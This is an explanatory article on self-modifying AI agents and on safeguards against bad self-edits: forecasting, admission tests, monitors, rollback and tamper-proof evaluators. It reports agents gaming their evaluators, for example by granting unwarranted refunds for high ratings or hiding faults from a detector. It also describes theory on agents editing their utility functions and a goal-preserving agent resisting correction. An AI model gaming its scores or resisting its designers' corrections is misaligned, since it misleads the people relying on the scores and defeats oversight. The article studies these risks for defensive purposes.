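In one simulation, a customer-service agent saved its past actions and the ratings users gave them. Between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with high ratings, and its rate of unsafe answers rose sharply. A company that looked only at the ratings would think the agent had improved, even as it gave away the company's money.

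In further tests covering sales, customer service, medicine and finance, leading models took harmful shortcuts in about 72% of cases on average when they had records of past successes, and in none without them. The researchers wrote the records by hand to make the shortcuts tempting, so the 72% is not an estimate of how often this happens in normal use.

In the separate experiment that The Decoder described, an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine also raised a metric without solving the problem it stood for. The system counts such an edit as progress because it selects agents by score and has no other measure of whether they solved the problem.

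Suppose a detector checks 100 answers for a certain fault and finds it in 70, so the agent scores 30%. One edit repairs ten of the faulty answers and raises the score to 40%. If another edit instead changes the format of the answers so that the detector no longer finds the fault, the score rises to 100% even though all 70 answers are still faulty.

Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's rule for picking parents, the second agent would be about 3.7 times as likely to become a parent as the first, if both had the same number of children. Its children would inherit the change. Genuine repairs would then stop raising the score, so selection would not favour them.

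More testing, even on held-out tasks, would not help if every test used the same detector. A fixed evaluator prevents the agent from changing the detector's code, but the agent still controls the answers the detector reads.

In their paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-improvement could make misaligned behaviour worse if benchmarks leave out properties such as safety. They suggest evaluating these properties too. This would help when a benchmark ignores safety, but an agent could also game the new measure.

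This failure occurred in a system whose agents edit part of their own improvement procedure, but a system with a fixed procedure would also keep the same edit if it selected by the same score.

### When a rational agent would keep its goal

An agent can game its evaluator without changing its goal, but one that can edit all of itself could also replace that goal with an easier one. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent system would avoid this, because it is more likely to achieve its current goal if its future self still pursues it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that whether an agent keeps its goal depends on how it evaluates its future.

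Their example is an agent that plays chess for rewards. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function, which scores outcomes, with one that always returns 1. They consider three types of agent:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future outcome by the utility function it will have then.
- An ignorant agent uses its current utility function, but ignores how a self-edit will change its later actions.
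- A realistic agent uses its current utility function and takes those changes into account.

The agent's aim is to maximise its expected total utility, with later rewards counting for less. If every step brings utility u, the total is

u + γu + γ²u + … = u/(1 − γ),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent averages 0.5 per step when it plays properly. After the edit, it no longer cares about winning and averages only 0.1 by its original utility function. Counting from the first move after the choice, the three agents compare these totals:

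| Agent | Without the edit | With the edit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Makes the edit |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Has no preference |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Rejects the edit |

Everitt and colleagues prove the general version of each result. A hedonistic agent can get the highest possible value by giving itself a utility function that is always satisfied. An ignorant agent may damage itself because it sees no difference between good and bad self-edits. A realistic agent makes only self-edits that leave its later actions equally good by its original utility function. It could still adopt faster code that behaves the same way.

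The result for realistic agents needs strong assumptions. The agent must start with the best possible policy given its beliefs, and know how each self-edit would change its later behaviour. Its utility function and beliefs about the environment must not depend on the self-edits. The guarantee also covers only situations that the agent reaches.

Agents built on language models don't meet these conditions. Their edits often break tasks the agents used to solve, so they can't reliably predict what an edit will do. In this respect they are closer to the ignorant agent, though they don't maximise a utility function, which the theory assumes agents do.

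Even a realistic agent could game its evaluator, because the theorem covers changes to the utility function but not to the information the function receives. The chess agent would refuse to replace its utility function, but it might alter the chess program to report wins that never happened, which would fully serve its original goal if that goal is a high recorded score.

Preserving a goal can also be harmful. A realistic agent that is supposed to learn what people value by updating its utility function may turn that learning off to protect its current one. For the same reason, it would resist its designers if they gave it the wrong goal and later tried to correct it.

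## How can regressions be predicted, caught and undone?

A system can guard against a bad self-edit at four points: before it tests the edit, when it decides whether to keep it, while the new version is running, and after performance has dropped. Most of the evidence on these safeguards comes from agents that edit only their task policy.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

Testing a child takes a lot of work, so a system can save effort by estimating an edit's effect first. Darzi and colleagues used their formula, fitted to past edits, to choose among eight proposals. *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) instead uses a forecast to improve a single proposal.

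They added a forecasting program to Hyperagents. It gives a language model the parent's code and results, the proposed change and the record of earlier edits, and the model estimates the child's chance of solving each task. For coding tasks, the forecast also separates wrong solutions from unfinished runs and empty answers, because these need different repairs. The system requests one revision of the edit if

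ŷ − b < y,

where ŷ is the child's predicted score, b is the average amount by which the forecaster has overestimated recent scores, and y is the parent's measured score. Suppose the parent solved 50% of the tasks, the forecast for the child is 55%, and recent forecasts were 8 points too high. The corrected forecast is 47%, so the system sends the edit back with the task-by-task predictions.

The system then tests the child even if the second forecast is no better, so the forecaster can make a regression less likely but cannot block it.

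Xie and colleagues ran each system five times for 40 generations on Polyglot's programming exercises. On 166 held-out tasks, the best agents from the forecasting runs beat the starting agent by a median of 13.25 points (22 tasks), compared with 5.42 points (nine tasks) for Hyperagents. But the forecasting runs used more than three times as many tokens. Xie and colleagues also averaged the best score found so far over the whole run. The forecasting system's average was 46% higher over 40 generations (0.306 against 0.210), but only 10.9% higher when both systems had the same token budget.

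The advantage may also come from the revision instead of the forecast. One control version revised every draft once without any prediction:

| Version | Average score of children on ten initial tasks | Children that reached the full test | Tokens per run (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents, no revision | 17.00% | 5.0% | 49 |
| Every draft revised, no forecast | 29.25% | 35.0% | 139 |
| Every draft revised, with forecast | 36.50% | 57.5% | 208 |
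| Revised only after a low forecast | 29.50% | 45.0% | 170 |

Most of the improvement comes from reconsidering the draft. Forecasts seem to help when the system revises every draft, but the version that revises only after a low forecast produced children about as good as those revised without a forecast. That version's best-so-far average was 0.044 higher than the control's (95% interval −0.065 to 0.093), so five runs are too few to tell whether the forecast helped.

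In one run, a draft had some prompt text outside its quotation marks, which made the program invalid. The forecast gave an 88% chance that every task would end unfinished, and the improvement procedure fixed the error. The child then solved 11 tasks. The forecast was useful here, although an ordinary syntax check would have found the same error with much less computation.

The improvement procedure also rewrites the forecaster every five generations, and the system adopts the new version only if it predicts the next five edits more accurately. In 19 of 28 comparisons, the new version had a lower prediction error on individual tasks. On maths grading, the final agents scored 4 points higher on held-out tasks when they started with a forecaster developed on paper review and robotics than when they started with a fresh one.

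Even a perfect forecast of this kind would misjudge the two edits compared earlier, because it predicts the score immediately after the edit. It would approve edit A, which raises the score but makes later edits worse, and send back edit B, which lowers the score but makes later edits better. Xie and colleagues suggest extending the forecasts to sequences of edits whose early steps bring little gain.

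Writing predictions down before a test and checking them afterwards also makes it harder to invent an explanation for a lucky gain. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026), each round of edits comes with a list of the tasks it should fix and those it may break. The next round compares that list with the test results.

### Deciding whether to keep an edit

An edit can fix the problem it was written for and still make the agent worse. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. After a failure, the agent in this study writes itself new rules, such as checking a file path before deleting anything. A separate program decides which rules become permanent.

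Where possible, this program replays up to three recorded sessions in which the failure occurred and up to two protected sessions, in which the agent did something well. It scores each session on several measures from 0 to 1. It accepts a rule that raises the target measure by at least 0.05 in one failed session and lowers no measure by that much in any session.

The agent proposed 2,306 rules over 16 runs. The program used replay to decide on 803 of them, accepting 420 and rejecting 383. Of the rejected rules, 172 did not fix the failure they targeted, and 211 fixed it but damaged behaviour that used to work. Those 211 were about a third of the 631 rules that fixed their target, and a test of the target alone would have accepted them.

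The true share could be higher or lower. Two protected sessions cover very little of what an agent does, so the replays must have missed some harm. But agents also behave differently from one run to the next, and Tayebati and colleagues did not check how often repeating a replay gives the same result, so some of the 211 rules may have been harmless.

The other 1,503 rules got a weaker test, which only checks whether the failure becomes rarer over the next three sessions. If the system has no earlier failure rate, it assumes 100%, so one session without the failure is enough for a rule to pass. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks where replay was impossible, the system rejected no rules.

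Agents with the harness completed more of their tasks than agents without it in all 16 comparisons, though only two of the differences were significant on their own. Runs with the harness cost 1.72 times as much and took 1.7 to 7 times as long. The comparison agents could not write rules, so the experiment shows the benefit of the whole system, not of the admission test alone. Tayebati and colleagues did not test a version that accepts every rule immediately, which would have separated the test's effect from that of writing rules.

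### Small losses that add up

Testing each edit separately does not protect against the combined effect of many edits. In one of the five configurations that Tayebati and colleagues followed over time, the agent with the harness started 0.017 ahead of the agent without it and finished 0.016 behind, as its active rules grew from 13 to 70, each individually approved. The rules may have contradicted one another, or there may have been too many for the model to use well. A trend this strong would arise by chance about 2% of the time in a single configuration, but about 10% of the time in at least one of five, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

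The system also had a test for the whole set of rules, but it missed the decline because it replayed only recorded failures and flagged only drops of at least 0.05 in a single case. The decline was about 0.03 and spread over many tasks.

*HarnessX* (2026) describes a clearer case under a stricter rule. The system rejected any edit that made the agent fail even one task it had already solved, with two attempts allowed per task. Five edits of the same type passed in a row, and the score fell by 14% after the sixth, although no single edit had violated the rule.

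### How many tasks a test needs

A better admission test looks at which tasks had different results instead of comparing two average scores. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) counts a win when only the new version solves a task and a loss when only the old version does, and ignores the other tasks. If an edit has no net effect, each counted task is equally likely to be a win or a loss. Five wins and three losses would raise the average score, but at least five wins in eight would happen by chance 36% of the time. Eight wins and no losses would happen by chance only 0.4% of the time.

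This test raised the final score by an average of 8.7 points across 20 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with a rule that accepts any higher score. With DeepSeek-V4 on OfficeQA, a set of questions about office documents, the score rose from 32.9 to 45.1. The share of previously solved tasks broken by accepted edits fell from 42.8% to zero, though this is less impressive because the test limits that share directly. Wang and colleagues reuse the same validation tasks throughout a trial, so their limit on errors applies to each comparison, not to the whole trial.

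The typical edit that He found in the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs repaired about seven tasks and broke about six, which gives such a test almost no evidence of improvement. If each of those thirteen tasks were equally likely to be repaired or broken, at least seven would be repaired exactly half the time. The system needs many more tasks to detect a small effect.

Let p be the share of tasks whose outcome changes and d the net change in score. Each task counts as +1 if the edit repairs it, −1 if the edit breaks it and 0 otherwise. The variance of this number is p if the edit has no net effect, and p − d² if it has a net effect of d. The number of tasks needed is then

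n = (1.96√p + 0.84√(p − d²))² / d².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test gives a false positive in 5% of cases where there is no change. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real effect of size d, at 80%. With 13 of 58 tasks changing, p is 22.4%. Detecting a net loss of 2 points (d = 0.02) then requires n = (0.928 + 0.397)² / 0.0004, or about 4,400 tasks.

| Net loss in points | Tasks needed |
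|---|---|
| 1 | 17,600 |
| 2 | 4,400 |
| 5 | 700 |
| 10 | 170 |
| 17 | 60 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine tested most of its agents on 60 tasks or fewer, so it could reliably detect only very large losses. Detecting a 5-point loss takes 700 tasks. The Statistical Gödel Machine's simplest test would need 2,400, because it allows for the possibility that every task's result changes.

With only a few hundred tasks, a system has to choose between rejecting most small improvements and accepting many small losses.

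A system needs fewer tasks to detect a loss if fewer outcomes change. At p = 10%, detecting a 2-point loss takes about 2,000 tasks. Some changes are only noise, which the system can reduce by running each task several times. He's second study gives mixed results on whether restricting an edit to one part of the agent also limits changes. Compared with rewriting the whole text, editing one section of the instructions broke 0.6 points fewer correct answers with Qwen3-4B and 2.4 points more with Phi-4-mini. In an agent that wrote short programs, editing a single helper function broke 4.5 points more correct answers, but the overall score was 6.8 points higher.

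### Noticing a failure after the test

An edit that passes every test can still fail later, when nobody is checking the results. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) studied whether agents prepare for this. The agents wrote programs for five kinds of task and improved them over repeated trials. The programs then ran without the agents, and the researchers changed the environment. A program failed if it kept less than half of its original score.

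The instructions for some programs told the agent to write checks on whatever its rules relied on. The table gives the share of failures that set off no alarm, for programs written by OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The outcome rule raises an alarm when a program's successes fall below half their usual number. The general monitor raises one when any of many recorded statistics leaves its normal range.

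| Task | Failures | Agent's own checks | Outcome rule | General monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (arcade game) | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% |
| Kangaroo (arcade game) | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% |
| Running a web service | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| AppWorld (everyday apps) | 28 | 89% | – | 61% |
| Craftax (survival game) | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The simple outcome rule did much better than the agent's own checks in the two arcade games and the web service, but in Craftax the agent's own checks caught all eight failures and the outcome rule missed two. The researchers could not use the rule in AppWorld, because a program there cannot check whether its report is correct. The general monitor also caught every failure in Craftax, but that result is worthless because it raised alarms on 68% of normal days too.

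One Seaquest program shows why the agent's own checks failed. In the game, a submarine rescues divers, and the program checked that touching a diver added one to the number on board. The researchers then made the divers swim away. Rescues fell from 3.6 per game to zero, but the submarine never touched a diver, so the check never ran and raised no alarm.

The same agents could usually repair these failures. When the researchers called Codex back without telling it what had changed, it repaired 69 of the 77 Seaquest failures that had raised no alarm, and all 92 in the web service and AppWorld. On 104 Seaquest failures, a one-bit alert, showing only that something was wrong, worked about as well as a full report. The difference was −0.01 (90% interval −0.05 to 0.02), well within the 0.10 margin the researchers had set in advance.

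The outcome therefore depends on whether the agent is called in time. Cao and colleagues replayed ten-day periods in which Seaquest programs failed partway through. Without any call, the programs achieved 35% of their normal total. The agent's own checks raised this to 46%, and the general monitor raised it to 81%. A perfect repairer would have added only 1 percentage point to the 46% if the agent's own checks had still triggered the call.

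A sensitive monitor calls the agent more often, and each call uses computation and gives the agent another chance to break something. In Seaquest, the general monitor raised an alarm in 69% of the cases where the environment had changed but the program still worked, compared with 11% for the outcome rule.

The instructions caused part of the problem. The system chose which program versions to keep by task score alone, so it didn't reward good checks. When Cao and colleagues told Codex that its checks were the only thing that could call it back, new programs missed 6% of failures in Seaquest instead of 69%, and 0% in AppWorld instead of 95%. Three open models given the same explanation in AppWorld still missed between 84% and 100% of failures.

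Repairs can also cause regressions. When run in the original environment, repaired AppWorld programs scored less than half of what they had before after one of Codex's 58 repairs, 14 of 64 by Qwen3.8-27B, 13 of 61 by Mistral-Medium-3.5 and 13 of 56 by gemma-4-31B. A repair is a self-edit, so it should pass the same admission test as any other, including tasks from before the change.

These failures came from changes in the environment, while the agents that wrote the programs stayed fixed. Detecting a fault in an improvement procedure is harder. The closest equivalent of the outcome rule would raise an alarm when edits stop bringing gains, but gains normally shrink as an agent gets better. A system could avoid such false alarms by periodically running its current procedure on the same starting agent, as in the imp@k measure, but each check would take many extra edits and tests.

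### Three ways to go back

Once a system has found a regression, it can return to the parent, branch from an older version in an archive, or keep going and return the best validated version at the end. These methods protect against different losses:

| Problem | Rollback to the parent | Archive | Returning the best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test detects a bad edit at once | Removes the edit | Keeps better versions available | Leaves the edit out of the result |
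| Damage appears several edits later | Leaves the cause in place | Allows a restart from before the cause | Leaves the drop out of the result, but wastes the later steps |
| The improvement procedure gets worse while the task score holds | No effect | Helps only if the system picks an older parent | No effect |
| The agent gets worse at something the test leaves out | No effect | No effect without a new test | No effect |

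Rollback requires the fewest resources of any method because it needs only one saved version. It works well when a bad edit lowers the score immediately. But in the *HarnessX* case, undoing the sixth edit would remove the visible drop and leave in place the five earlier edits that led to it.

A strict rollback rule also discards edits whose benefits appear only later, so some systems wait before undoing an edit. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* describes a rule that tolerates a drop of up to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system returns to its best version only after two rounds without improvement or a drop of 0.25. When it compares versions, it subtracts twice the share of previously solved tasks that the new version breaks from the new version's gain. A 5-point gain that breaks 5% of those tasks therefore counts as a 5-point loss. Waiting gives edits like B a chance to help, but it leaves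 harmful edits in place for longer.

An archive is the only one of the three methods that lets a system reconsider an old decision. If edit A damaged the improvement procedure, the archive still holds the version from before A, and the system can try edit B from there. But the system has to select that version, and a rule that favours high scores will often pick A's descendants first. Stored scores can also be out of date, as they were in the trials where the permission rules changed.

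Returning the best version keeps the final validation score from falling below the starting agent's, but it doesn't prevent a bad edit from derailing the trial. If an edit ruins the improvement procedure at step 10 of 100, the system may waste the next 90 steps. Because of the winner's curse, the chosen version may also do worse than the starting agent on new tasks.

The methods work best together, with an archive to search from and a fresh set of tasks for choosing the final version. Even then, restoring old code may not restore everything. *EvoUndo* (2026) points out that an edit can improve performance and pass ordinary regression tests while destroying information. Suppose a self-edit shortens the agent's notes to save space. If the system later restores the old code, that code will read the shortened notes, and the deleted text is gone unless the system saved it separately.

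### Keeping the safeguards out of the agent's reach

None of these methods is reliable if the agent can edit the evaluator or the rollback mechanism. Suppose a self-edit accidentally swaps two scores in the code that compares a child with its parent. The system now keeps regressions and discards improvements. It cannot rely on testing to catch and undo this edit, because the test uses the same faulty comparison. Similarly, an edit that deletes old files might remove the only working version.

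An agent that can edit its evaluator can raise its score without solving more tasks. Returning the highest-scoring version would then make things worse, since that version would have the most inflated score.

For these reasons, the agent in the Self-Healing Harness cannot edit the evaluator, the admission test, the recorded sessions or the log of accepted rules. Xie and colleagues let their agent rewrite the forecaster, but they use a fixed measure of prediction error to decide whether to adopt the new one. Hyperagents also keeps its evaluator fixed, and Organon's agent can reverse its own revisions but cannot change the official score.

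This separation has limits. Tayebati and colleagues assume that their agent does not try to get around the admission test, for instance by storing instructions somewhere the harness does not check. A fixed evaluator can also be wrong. During development, the language models that scored their sessions marked agents down for using the harness's own read-only tools. In one sample, the models blamed these tools in 14% of their written explanations and wrongly gave 31 sessions a score of zero. After the researchers clarified the scoring instructions, the share fell to 0.17%, and one session wrongly scored zero. An agent that cannot edit its evaluator cannot correct such errors, so people have to keep checking the evaluator.
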